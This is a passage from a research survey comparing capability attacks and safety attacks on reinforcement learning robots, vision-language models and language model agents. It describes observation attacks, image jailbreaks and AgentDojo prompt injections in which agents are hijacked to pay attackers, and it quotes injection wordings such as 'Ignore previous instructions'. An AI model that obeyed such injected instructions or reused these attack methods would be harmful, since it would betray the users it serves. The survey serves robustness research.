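This does not explain why the other two attackers did so poorly. The maximum-reward attacker reduced the drone's reward from 707 to 122, a worse result than not attacking at all. Liu and colleagues believe that the strength of such attacks depends heavily on how accurately the attacker has learned to estimate reward and cost. The maximum-cost attacker also caused less cost than the maximum-reward attacker on Ant-Run and both of the other Circle tasks, which could not happen if it were finding the true worst case. One plausible reason is that a safe agent receives reward at every step but rarely incurs any cost, so the attacker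 has little data for learning which situations are dangerous.

### The same car with different training

The effect of a capability attack also depends on the agent's training method. Liu and colleagues repeated the car experiments with two other safe reinforcement learning methods, FOCOPS and CVPO. The costs on Car-Circle were as follows.

| Training method | No attack | MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
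|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.3 | 4.9 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| FOCOPS | 0.0 | 19.9 | 31.3 | 48.9 |
| CVPO | 0.0 | 49.3 | 98.0 | 51.5 |

MAD left one agent just inside the cost limit and pushed another to ten times the limit, even though the car, task and budget were the same. It did almost as much damage against the CVPO agent as the maximum-reward attacker did. No fixed rule could convert a MAD result on one of these agents into a safety estimate for another.

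Liu and colleagues trained seven kinds of car on Car-Run without any defence against attacks, including four versions of a method called SAC-Lagrangian. The two that earned the most reward without an attack, 561 and 545, also had the highest costs under the maximum-cost attack, 184 and 168. The other five earned between 435 and 530 and had costs between 23 and 90. The faster cars presumably drove closer to the speed limit, where the theory places the best policy, so a small push was enough to take them over it. The slower five show no clear pattern among themselves, and these results come from a single task in which skill and speed are nearly the same thing.

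### An attacker with only recordings

Liu and colleagues' attackers can look inside the agent's neural network, which few real attackers could do. The attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does not have this access. It has 20 recorded runs of an agent behaving safely and can practise in the same environment, but it isn't told the safety limit. From the runs and the practice, it estimates which situations the agent avoids, a technique called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and then tries to bring those situations about.

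The tests covered car and drone tasks like those above and MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with three attack budgets for each of five environments. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more cost than random noise, the only other kind of attack with equally little access. In seven conditions it also beat both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers, even though they could use the agent's internal estimates.

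At the largest budget shown for each environment, average cost rose from 0.10 to 257 on CarRun, from 1.14 to 125 on CarCircle and from 0.01 to 11.9 on MetaDrive. The MetaDrive car's reward fell by only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7.

In DroneRun, the cost rose from 8.7 to 256 as the budget grew, while the drone's reward under attack rose from 829 to 964. Fan and colleagues conclude that reward can mask deteriorating safety. However, the drone earned 1,137 without an attack, so its reward was 27% below normal at the low end of that range and 15% below at the high end. An alarm set for a 10% drop would have gone off in both cases, but the size of the drop would still have misled the operator, because the more dangerous attack caused the smaller drop.

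Fan and colleagues also ran a control to separate the effect of an attack's direction from the effect of its strength. They kept the search and the budget the same but scrambled the information about which behaviour was safe, so the attack was just as strong but its direction was unrelated to the safety limit. The averages below are for cost.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Scrambled aim | Safety aim |
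|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

The scrambled attack harmed safety only somewhat more than random noise on three tasks, and less than noise on DroneRun. Restoring the correct aim increased the harm on all four. The relative increase was largest on DroneCircle, where the safety attacks of Liu and colleagues had worked poorly. This suggests that those attacks failed there because they relied on poor estimates of the danger, though the two experiments used different agents and budgets. For this control, Fan and colleagues let the attacker use the agent's internals and ran each condition only 20 times.

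The experiments also included an attacker that pushes the agent away from its recorded behaviour without estimating a safety limit. Like MAD, this attacker aims to make the agent act unusually. The unusual behaviour was often unsafe, but the attack with an estimated limit caused a higher safety cost than the best of three such methods in 9 of 12 conditions. With a budget of 0.10 on CarCircle, for example, its cost was 96.8, compared with 62.6 for the best of the three.

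Zhu and colleagues also attacked their teams of agents. Agents the attacker leaves alone can partly compensate for misled teammates, for instance by keeping clear of one that strays, so the attack is designed to succeed even against their most protective response. Across several environments and training methods, it caused the highest safety cost of the attacks they compared while keeping the team's reward close to normal. Most earlier attacks on such teams had targeted only reward. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that safety rules may make teams easier to attack, because agents that coordinate to stay within shared limits become more predictable.

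### On a physical robot, the two attacks tie

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The robot earned reward for forward speed and lost 10 points for leaving the track. Their safety score for each 300-step segment was the percentage of steps in which the robot drove or turned too fast, including any steps it missed after leaving the track. The score was 9.0% with no attack and 8.0% with random noise.

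| Attack | Access to the robot's own policy | Average score | Segments that ended off the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety aim | Yes | 81.9% | 5 of 5 |
| MAD | Yes | 83.9% | 5 of 5 |
| Maximum cost | Yes | 22.5% | 3 of 10 |
| Safety aim | No | 65.2% | 17 of 19 |
| MAD, first version | No | 34.7% | 4 of 10 |
| MAD, second version | No | 30.8% | 6 of 15 |

When attackers could use the robot's policy directly, the capability attack was as dangerous as the safety attack. A robot that steers badly enough leaves the track, which both lowers its reward and counts against its safety, as with the delivery robot that crashes instead of stalling. The maximum-cost attack mostly made the robot slow down, because it could hardly change the robot's own estimate of future cost within the budget.

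The attacks no longer tied when the attacker had to work from a copy of the policy learned from recordings. Both versions of MAD scored about half as much as the attack with a safety aim. A tester with full access could have used MAD to find this robot's main hazard, but one with only recordings would have underestimated it. The full-access comparison used five segments per attack, so it could easily have missed a real difference between them.

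This experiment is valuable because nearly all the other evidence comes from simulators, but it is a modest test. The attackers altered the numbers that the robot's software had extracted from its camera image, not the scene in front of the camera, and the track was indoors with fixed starting points.

### What a single cost number leaves out

In the physical test, leaving the track is the worst possible outcome, since every missed step counts as a violation. In MetaDrive, Fan and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule. The cost counts only steps above 10 kilometres per hour, and collisions and leaving the road end the run without adding to it. An attack that steered a slow car into a wall could score zero, while one that made it drive at 11 kilometres per hour on an empty road would score at every step.

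A run that ends early also stops accumulating cost. On DroneCircle, larger budgets raised the share of runs that ended early from 4% to 94%, so the total cost fell even as the cost per step kept rising. How researchers count a crash can therefore affect whether a capability attack appears to threaten safety.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RAT* that lowering an agent's reward is too crude a test because reward does not capture complex safety requirements. They give the example of a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker who minimises its reward only keeps it away from the coins, much like the attacker who makes the delivery robot stall, and does not test whether it can be made to hit the bomb. They add that real attackers seldom know the reward developers used in training. Minimising reward is still a common goal in attack research. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State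 Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines the attacker's objective as minimising the agent's long-term reward.

Bai and colleagues let the attacker specify the behaviour it wants through preferences instead of a reward or cost. A judge compares pairs of short clips and picks the one closer to the desired behaviour, and the attack learns from those choices. In their main experiments, the judge was a program that always answered correctly.

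The method was tested on simulated robot arms in two sets of eight tasks. In the first set, the attacker wanted the arm to move an object to the wrong place. In the second, the attacker wanted it to do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window that it should open. On average, the attack succeeded in 85% of runs in the first set and 91% in the second, while random noise almost never worked.

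Bai and colleagues compared RAT with two earlier methods, SA-RL and PA-AD, which researchers had built to minimise reward. They gave both older methods the new target behaviour in place of the usual goal, so the results compare ways of searching for the same behaviour rather than capability attacks with safety attacks. Even with a perfect way to score that behaviour, SA-RL succeeded in 63% of runs in the first set and 24% in the second, and PA-AD in 1% and 23%. The case against reward as a test rests on the argument about the coins and the bomb, with support from the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

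The comparison does show how much a safety test's result depends on the search method. A tester who used only PA-AD on the first set would have concluded that the arms were almost impossible to misdirect, although RAT could misdirect them most of the time. Using only RAT could also mislead a tester, since SA-RL with a perfect score beat it on two of those eight tasks.

Bai and colleagues also attacked agents trained to make simulated animals and people move. They made a cheetah run backwards rapidly and a two-legged walker balance on one foot. A capability test could give running backwards and falling over the same low score, although only running backwards shows that an attacker can redirect the agent's skills. Neither these behaviours nor closing a window is harmful in itself. The experiments show that attackers can steer such agents precisely, but whether that is dangerous depends on what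 the agent controls.

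## Whether defences against capability attacks also protect safety

If two attacks exploit the same weakness, repairing it should weaken both. Researchers can test this by hardening a system against one kind of attack and comparing how it and an unhardened copy respond to the other kind. They also need to check that the defence works against the attack it was built for, since an ineffective defence cannot show whether protection carries over. The hardened system must still do its task, because failing at the task can make it look safe. For example, a robot that has learned to stand still would stay within a speed limit only because it no longer moves.

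In theory, smoothing a policy limits both the reward it can lose and the extra safety cost it can incur under attack, so this defence should also protect safety. Training an agent only to keep its reward high under attack should not have that effect. The experiments only partly support these predictions.

### Smoothing a safe robot

Zhang and colleagues designed a smoothing defence for ordinary reinforcement learning agents, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to safe ones under the name SA-PPOL. At each observation s that the robot meets in training, the MAD attacker chooses a false observation, and training penalises the resulting change in the robot's action probabilities. In simplified form, it minimises

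$$L_{\text{PPOL}}(\pi)+\beta\sum_{s}\ \max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here L_PPOL is the loss of the usual safe training method, PPO-Lagrangian. B(s) is the set of false observations within the budget, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, which contains neither reward nor cost.

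For comparison, Liu and colleagues also trained robots directly on a safety attack, a method called ADV-PPOL. These robots act on falsified observations throughout training and are penalised for any violations that result. The attacker can alter the observations only slightly at first and more as training goes on, so that the robots can still learn the task.

| Robot and task | Cost under maximum-cost attack: undefended | SA-PPOL | ADV-PPOL | Reward without attack: undefended | SA-PPOL | ADV-PPOL |
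|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 561 | 534 | 506 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 52.4 | 3.0 | 346 | 339 | 263 |
| Ant-Run | 65.6 | 70.5 | 2.2 | 703 | 700 | 615 |
| Car-Circle | 38.6 | 126.3 | 1.4 | 447 | 436 | 270 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 72.8 | 0.9 | 707 | 600 | 310 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.4 | 76.5 | 1.9 | 187 | 198 | 122 |

SA-PPOL lowered the cost on two tasks and raised it on the other four. All six smoothed robots went well over the cost limit of 5.

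The tripling on Car-Circle exaggerates the damage from smoothing, because the maximum-reward attack had already raised the undefended car's cost to 89.2. Under the most harmful attack on each version, the smoothed car's cost was about 40% higher than the undefended car's. The two ants' highest costs barely changed with smoothing, going from 121 to 123 on Run and from 81 to 82 on Circle.

Drone-Circle is the most worrying case. AMAD, the version of MAD for risky states, raised the undefended drone's cost to 29.0 but the smoothed drone's to only 1.9. It also took away almost none of the smoothed drone's reward, so the defence worked against the kind of attack it was built for. Yet the maximum-cost attack did three times as much harm to the smoothed drone as to the undefended one. A developer who found the drone's weakness with AMAD, applied SA-PPOL and ran AMAD again would wrongly conclude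 that the drone was fixed.

### Smoothness or a safety margin

ADV-PPOL kept the average cost at 3.0 or less on every task under the attack used in its training. Under the maximum-reward attack, which was not used in its training, its cost was higher but never above 13.5. This protection reduced its reward when there was no attack, by between 10% (on Car-Run) and 56% (on Drone-Circle).

To test whether SA-PPOL failed only because MAD chose the wrong false observations for it to practise on, Liu and colleagues kept the penalty but let the maximum-cost attacker choose the observations. The cost on Car-Run fell further, to 3.3, but on Car-Circle it was still 91, and the ant on Circle failed to learn its task. They conclude that this kind of penalty does not work well for safe reinforcement learning, even with the right attack.

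Reward on the Car-Run task mostly measures speed, so the change in reward shows roughly how much an attack speeds the car up.

| Training | Reward without attack | Reward under maximum-cost attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 561 | 625 | 184.0 |
| Random noise | 557 | 584 | 183.8 |
| SA-PPOL | 534 | 567 | 13.8 |
| SA-PPOL with maximum-cost attacker | 552 | 568 | 3.3 |
| ADV-PPOL | 506 | 553 | 0.0 |

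The speed limit seems to correspond to a reward of about 565. Smoothing reduced the attack's effect as intended, adding only 32 points to the SA-PPOL car's reward, half of what the attack added to the undefended car's. The ADV-PPOL car gained more, 47 points, but it had learned to leave a margin and started so much slower that it stayed under the limit.

This fits the theoretical result that the best policy for a tempting problem sits exactly on the cost limit. A smooth policy changes less under attack, but if it is already at the limit, even a small change can take it over.

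### Steering a robot arm into the opposite task

Smoothing did much better in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024). Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks and attacked each arm to make it do the reverse of its task, such as closing a window it had learned to open. As in Bai and colleagues' experiments, none of these target behaviours is harmful in itself.

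All the defences compared came from earlier work on reward-minimising attacks, except TDRT-PPO, which the paper introduced. The scores below are the arm's rewards on the attacker's task under the most successful of six attacks, so lower scores mean a better defence. Policies trained to do the attacker's tasks earned 4,545 on average.

| Defence | What its training aims for | Close a window | Pull a handle | Open a tap | Close a drawer | Average of all ten |
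|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | High reward | 4,505 | 4,268 | 3,031 | 4,760 | 3,229 |
| ATLA-PPO | High reward under a reward-minimising attack | 4,270 | 532 | 4,383 | 4,858 | 2,849 |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | The same, with a different attacker | 4,041 | 512 | 2,358 | 4,868 | 2,453 |
| RAD-PPO | A small loss of reward under attack | 4,261 | 1,086 | 4,254 | 4,588 | 2,349 |
| WocaR-PPO | High worst-case reward, with smoothing in critical states | 575 | 33 | 3,012 | 4,867 | 1,687 |
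| SA-PPO | Smooth actions | 485 | 10 | 1,763 | 4 | 765 |
| TDRT-PPO | Smooth actions, above all early in a run | 482 | 7 | 1,942 | 4,860 | 1,282 |

Adversarial training against reward-minimising attacks helped in some cases, most of all on the handle task, but on average it cut the attacker's score by only 12% to 24%, compared with 76% for SA-PPO, the original version of the smoothing defence. On the tap task, adversarial training with ATLA-PPO made the arm easier to redirect than it was with no defence. Yamabe and colleagues explain that adversarial training prepares an agent only for the attack it has practised against, and a defender cannot know in advance which behaviour an attacker will want.

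They also prove a bound that doesn't depend on what the attacker wants. Let the attacker score each step with any function whose largest value is R̄, and let G be the increase in the total discounted score that an attack ν achieves. Then

$$G^2\ \le\ 2\bar{R}^2\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^t}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi\circ\nu(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

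The score could be a safety cost, so the bound also covers attacks on safety. Changes to the agent's actions early in a run contribute most because of the factor γ^t.

The time-discounted defence, TDRT-PPO, uses this by weighting the smoothness penalty at step t by γ^t. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty has its full weight at the start, 37% of it after 100 steps and 5% after 300. The agent is freer to react sharply to what it sees later in the run, which helps it do its own task. Without an attack, TDRT-PPO arms received 28% more reward on average than SA-PPO arms, and they resisted redirection about equally well on nine of the ten tasks.

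On the drawer task, though, the time-discounted defence, TDRT-PPO, failed completely, with an attack score of 4,860 against 4 for SA-PPO. Yamabe and colleagues note that SA-PPO's success came with a large drop in performance on the original task, where it earned 2,156 to TDRT-PPO's 4,237. Time discounting also calls for care where safety is at stake. Early steps dominate the bound partly because it gives less weight to the attacker's later gains, but a crash at the end of a trip is as bad as one at the beginning.

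Smoothing stops an attacker from making an arm close a window but not from making a car leave its safe strip, most likely because of how much the agent's behaviour has to change. An arm that has learned to open a window needs a long series of very different actions to close it, and smoothing prevents large differences. Yamabe and colleagues saw a similar effect in undefended arms, which were hardest to redirect when the behaviour the attacker wanted was least like their own. By contrast, a robot at the edge of its cost limit can exceed it with actions that barely differ from its usual ones.

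### The same hardened robots under another attack

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the robots that Liu and colleagues had hardened. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, they attacked the released versions using only recordings of safe behaviour. The costs below are for a budget of 0.10.

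| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| ADV-PPOL, maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| ADV-PPOL, maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| SA-PPOL, MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA-PPOL, maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA-PPOL, maximum-reward attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded (reward near zero) |

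Here every form of smoothing reduced the cost, while adversarial training gave uneven protection, even when the robot had trained on safety attacks. Smoothing again reduced performance somewhat. On DroneRun, the smoothed drone's reward without an attack was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended drone.

The larger budget probably explains much of ADV-PPOL's failure. Liu and colleagues trained the cars with a budget of 0.05 and the drones with 0.025, so this test allowed shifts two to four times as large. A margin that is wide enough for one budget can be too narrow for a larger one. Fan and colleagues saw this in cars that had no special defence but happened to drive more slowly. On CarRun, these cars incurred no cost at budgets up to 0.10, but they incurred costs between 29 and 68 at 0.20.

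The DroneRun column also makes adversarial training look worse than it was. At this budget, Fan and colleagues' attack harmed the undefended drone less than random noise did, so 65.6 understates how vulnerable that drone was.

The good results for smoothing need even more caution. Any shift allowed at a budget of 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10, so the worst-case cost for a given robot cannot be lower at the larger budget. But Liu and colleagues raised the cost of SA-PPOL cars on this task to 126 with the smaller budget, averaged over five cars, while Fan and colleagues reached only 56 with the larger one. For the version smoothed against the maximum-cost attack, the costs were 91 and 0.8 respectively. Fan and colleagues tested only one car per defence, and it may have been unusually safe. More probably, their attack missed violations that an attacker with full access could cause. Smoothing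 seems to protect a robot near its limit better from an attacker who cannot inspect its network than from one who can.

### Image encoders that resist both kinds of attack

The best evidence that defences against capability attacks also protect safety comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of them use CLIP, a network that converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a language model then takes as input. An attacker who slightly alters the pixels can change the embedding, and therefore how the language model responds.

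Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, hardened this encoder with a method called FARE. For each training image x, it minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

where φ_Org is the original encoder, φ the new one, and z an altered image in which no colour value has moved by more than ε. The new encoder thus learns to give an altered image the embedding that the original gave the unaltered one. This is smoothing, with no reference to any task or attacker's goal. Schlarmann and colleagues compared it with an older method, TeCoA, which trains the encoder to classify attacked images correctly and so uses a capability objective.

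The researchers put both hardened encoders, FARE and TeCoA, into LLaVA, an open vision-language model, without retraining the language model. An untargeted attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255 cut the original model's score for image captions from 115.5 to 3.1. Under the same attack, the model scored 40.9 with FARE and 35.3 with TeCoA. The researchers then tried to make the model output exact sentences chosen by the attacker, such as a link to a website or advice to sell stocks. This worked every time with the original encoder and never with either hardened one.

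For jailbreaks, they optimised an image to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful prompts.

| Largest change to a colour value | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

For perturbations of up to 32/255, hardening removed nearly all the harm that the attack had added. It could not make the model safer than it was without an attack, and the unattacked model already complied with about a third of the prompts. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

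These results count against half of the hypothesis, since training on a capability objective protected the model as well as smoothing did. The two methods probably have the same effect in this setting. Every pixel attack has to pass through the encoder, and an encoder almost has to become less sensitive to small pixel changes to classify attacked images correctly. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, can keep its reward under attack while its actions change completely.

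*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used two much larger encoders, H and G, that other researchers had trained on attacked images from the web. It also tested FARE and a related method, Sim-CLIP.

| Encoder | Caption score under untargeted attack | Toxic replies to 1,200 prompts under pixel jailbreak | Success of written jailbreak | Accuracy at reading text in normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
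| Original CLIP | 2.4 | 503 | 62.4% | 44.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 15.0 | 422 | 55.8% | 24.9% |
| FARE | 18.0 | 299 | 55.9% | 33.4% |
| Robust-LLaVA H | 43.9 | 272 | 45.4% | 25.1% |
| Robust-LLaVA G | 47.1 | 137 | 48.1% | 24.3% |

The first two tests rank the encoders in the same order, so the capability test correctly predicted which were more resistant to pixel jailbreaks. It predicted the size of the differences poorly, since H and G had similar caption scores but H gave twice as many toxic replies. The jailbreak could change each colour value by up to 128 out of 255, enough to turn any picture uniformly grey, so a better search would probably have found more toxic replies with every encoder.

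The written jailbreak places harmful words in the image alongside a harmful picture. It doesn't rely on the encoder misreading anything, and it still worked 45% of the time against the best encoder. Some of the improvement may come from the hardened encoders being much worse at reading text in ordinary images, since a model can't follow a harmful instruction it can't read. This can't be the whole explanation, because FARE reads considerably better than Sim-CLIP and defended at least as well against the written jailbreak.

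In a follow-up, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) again found that hardened encoders reduced toxic replies without any training on jailbreaks. They also measured the similarity between the embeddings of an attacked image and the original, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.53 for ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 for their best hardened model, which is direct evidence that the hardened model is smoother.

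When a whole vision-language model was trained on untargeted attacks starting from the ordinary encoder, its average caption score on normal images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it scored zero under a strong attack. The same training worked when it started from a hardened encoder, so the training objective alone was not enough to produce even capability robustness.

### Longer reasoning

Encoder training does not protect against harmful requests in plain words. To address those, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much computation two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used for reasoning before answering. They did not train the models on any of the attacks.

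In the capability attacks, the model had to solve an arithmetic or mathematics problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with many examples of wrong answers. More examples made the attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improved accuracy on adversarial images and helped the model resist instructions hidden in web pages.

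The results for misuse were mixed. In one test, an attacking program could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times, learning from each failure. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, and longer reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the models. The program often removed the harmful intent from a request, leaving a question the model's rules allowed it to answer, such as one about privacy technology. The grader still counted the answer as a successful attack if it was useful for the original purpose.

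Their other tests support this explanation. Longer reasoning did help when the model had to follow unambiguous rules, and it steadily improved scores against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. In a blind trial, 40 human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level of reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried successful prompts from one level on the others, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

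Someone who obtains useful information for a harmful purpose has succeeded, even if the model broke no rule. Longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules, but a question about whether a rule allows sharing information with both good and bad uses may not have a clear right answer, as an arithmetic problem does. Results from attacks that try to cause wrong answers are therefore likely to overstate how much longer reasoning protects against misuse.

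*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later showed that smaller open models can also benefit from longer reasoning, but that it makes models less robust if the intermediate steps are exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. It attributes this to how closely the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model that has learned to make sense of attacked inputs can use the extra reasoning to apply its safety instructions to them.

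## Language model agents scored for both failures under one attack

A language model agent that handles someone's email or bank account gets its task from the user, and a prompt injection gives it a second task from an attacker. After a single run, testers can check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted, so one attack tests both capability and safety. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark built around this idea. The models it tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the benchmark, and its first results show how the capability and safety measurements can diverge.

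### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker's tasks, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker's task in the same environment, which gives

$$40\times6+21\times5+20\times7+16\times9=629$$

security cases. In each case, the attacker's instructions sit in material that the agent has to read to do the user's task. When the agent has finished, an ordinary program inspects its output and the state of the accounts and messages. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

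The benchmark reports utility under attack and the targeted attack success rate, or hijack rate for short, both as shares of the security cases. It also reports benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack.

Suppose the user wants a bill paid and the attacker wants money. The agent can pay only the bill, only the attacker, both, or neither. An agent that pays only the bill scores the same on utility under attack as one that pays both, and the same on hijack rate as one that pays neither.

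This assumes that paying both counts as completing the user's task, and published descriptions differ on that. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as solving the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", which would make every hijack a capability failure as well. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who used the benchmark, describe the score as counting completed user tasks whether or not the attack succeeded. At least some later results must use the second definition. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which extended the benchmark with adaptive attacks, reports utility under attack of 42.4% and a hijack rate of 58.6% for an older model, GPT-4o-mini. These add up to 101%, so the model must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least four of the 389 cases.

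### Ten models from 2024

Debenedetti and colleagues attacked ten models with the same injection, a note disguised as an important message from the user. The table gives the models' scores in per cent, ordered by utility under attack. The last three columns compare each model's rank on utility under attack with its rank on hijack rate. Rank 1 is the highest score.

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Hijack rate | Utility rank | Hijack rank | Difference squared |
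|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4 | 54.1 | 28.6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 11.3 | 2 | 8 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 8.4 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1 | 34.2 | 12.2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 53.1 | 33.2 | 26.7 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6 | 28.9 | 25.6 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
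| Command-R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 10 | 6 | 16 |

The Spearman rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The squared differences in the table add up to 102, so

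$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times102}{10\times99}\approx0.38$$

The same method gives a correlation of 0.71 between benign utility and utility under attack, and 0.79 between benign utility and hijack rate. Debenedetti and colleagues published the scores but not these correlations, which are calculated here from their table.

Models with higher utility under attack had slightly higher hijack rates, if there was any relationship at all. The correlation was 0.38, whereas it would be negative if capability robustness predicted safety robustness. With only ten models, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time. Claude 3 Opus also has a large influence on the correlation. It kept working well and was hard to hijack, and leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.62.

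General competence probably explains most of this pattern. A model that is good at using tools completes more of the user's tasks, with or without an attack, and can also complete more of the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works.

Utility under attack also depends on both how well the agent performs without an attack and how much the attack reduces that performance. Subtracting it from benign utility isolates the loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the most, 27.0 percentage points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost nothing. The rank correlation between this loss and the hijack rate is 0.79, so the models that lost the most were mostly the ones that attackers hijacked most often. Hijacking causes some of the loss, because an agent that switches to the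 attacker's task may not return to the user's.

A tester who knows both utility scores can therefore learn something about hijacking from them, at least for this attack. The relationship has exceptions, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which lost fewer points than Llama 3 (9.4 against 16.2) but which attackers hijacked more often. The relationship is also weaker, at 0.54, when the loss is measured as a proportion of benign utility. Because the same injection caused both the loss and the hijacks, these figures do not show that the loss from an attack designed only to stop the agent from working would predict hijacking.

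### The baseline trap

Papers sometimes report the share of user tasks that an agent fails under attack as an "untargeted attack success rate". This counts every failure as the attacker's doing, including those that would have happened anyway. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the injection on GPT-4o, which failed 31.0% of the user tasks with no attack.

| Injection | User's task failed | Increase over no attack | Attacker's task completed |
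|---|---|---|---|
| "TODO" | 32.8% | 1.8 points | 3.7% |
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 33.2% | 2.2 points | 5.4% |
| Wording from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark | 31.5% | 0.5 points | 5.7% |
| "Important message" | 49.9% | 18.9 points | 47.7% or 57.7% |

The first three injections hijacked the agent in 4% to 6% of cases but may not have derailed it at all. The agent failed in about a third of cases under these injections, but that is at most 2.2 points above its failure rate without an attack, which has a margin of error of 3.6 points. Without that baseline, a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent is much easier to derail than to hijack.

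The paper gives two figures for how often the "important message" hijacked GPT-4o, apparently for the same attack. The lower figure fits better with the paper's statement that choosing the best of the four wordings for each case raised the attack's success rate by another 10%. By either figure, the injection hijacked the agent far more often than it caused an additional failure at the user's task.

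Choosing the best of several attacks can also overstate the effect of attacking. When Debenedetti and colleagues counted a case as derailed if any of the four wordings led to failure, the rate rose to 68.4%. Part of this rise could come from giving the agent four chances to fail. An agent that fails 31% of the time at random will fail at least once in four unattacked runs 77% of the time, while one that always fails the same 31% of tasks will stay at 31%. The 68.4% should therefore be compared with how often the agent fails at least once in four runs without an attack.

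The baseline also has to give each task the same weight as the attacked score does. AutoDojo's clean score counts each of 57 user tasks once, but its attacked score counts each banking task nine times and each Slack task five times, because banking has more attacker's tasks to pair with each user task. Claude Haiku 4.5 does much better on Slack than on banking. Its score appears to fall 8.8 points under attack, from 70.2% to 61.4%, but the drop is about 4.9 points when the clean score is weighted the same way.

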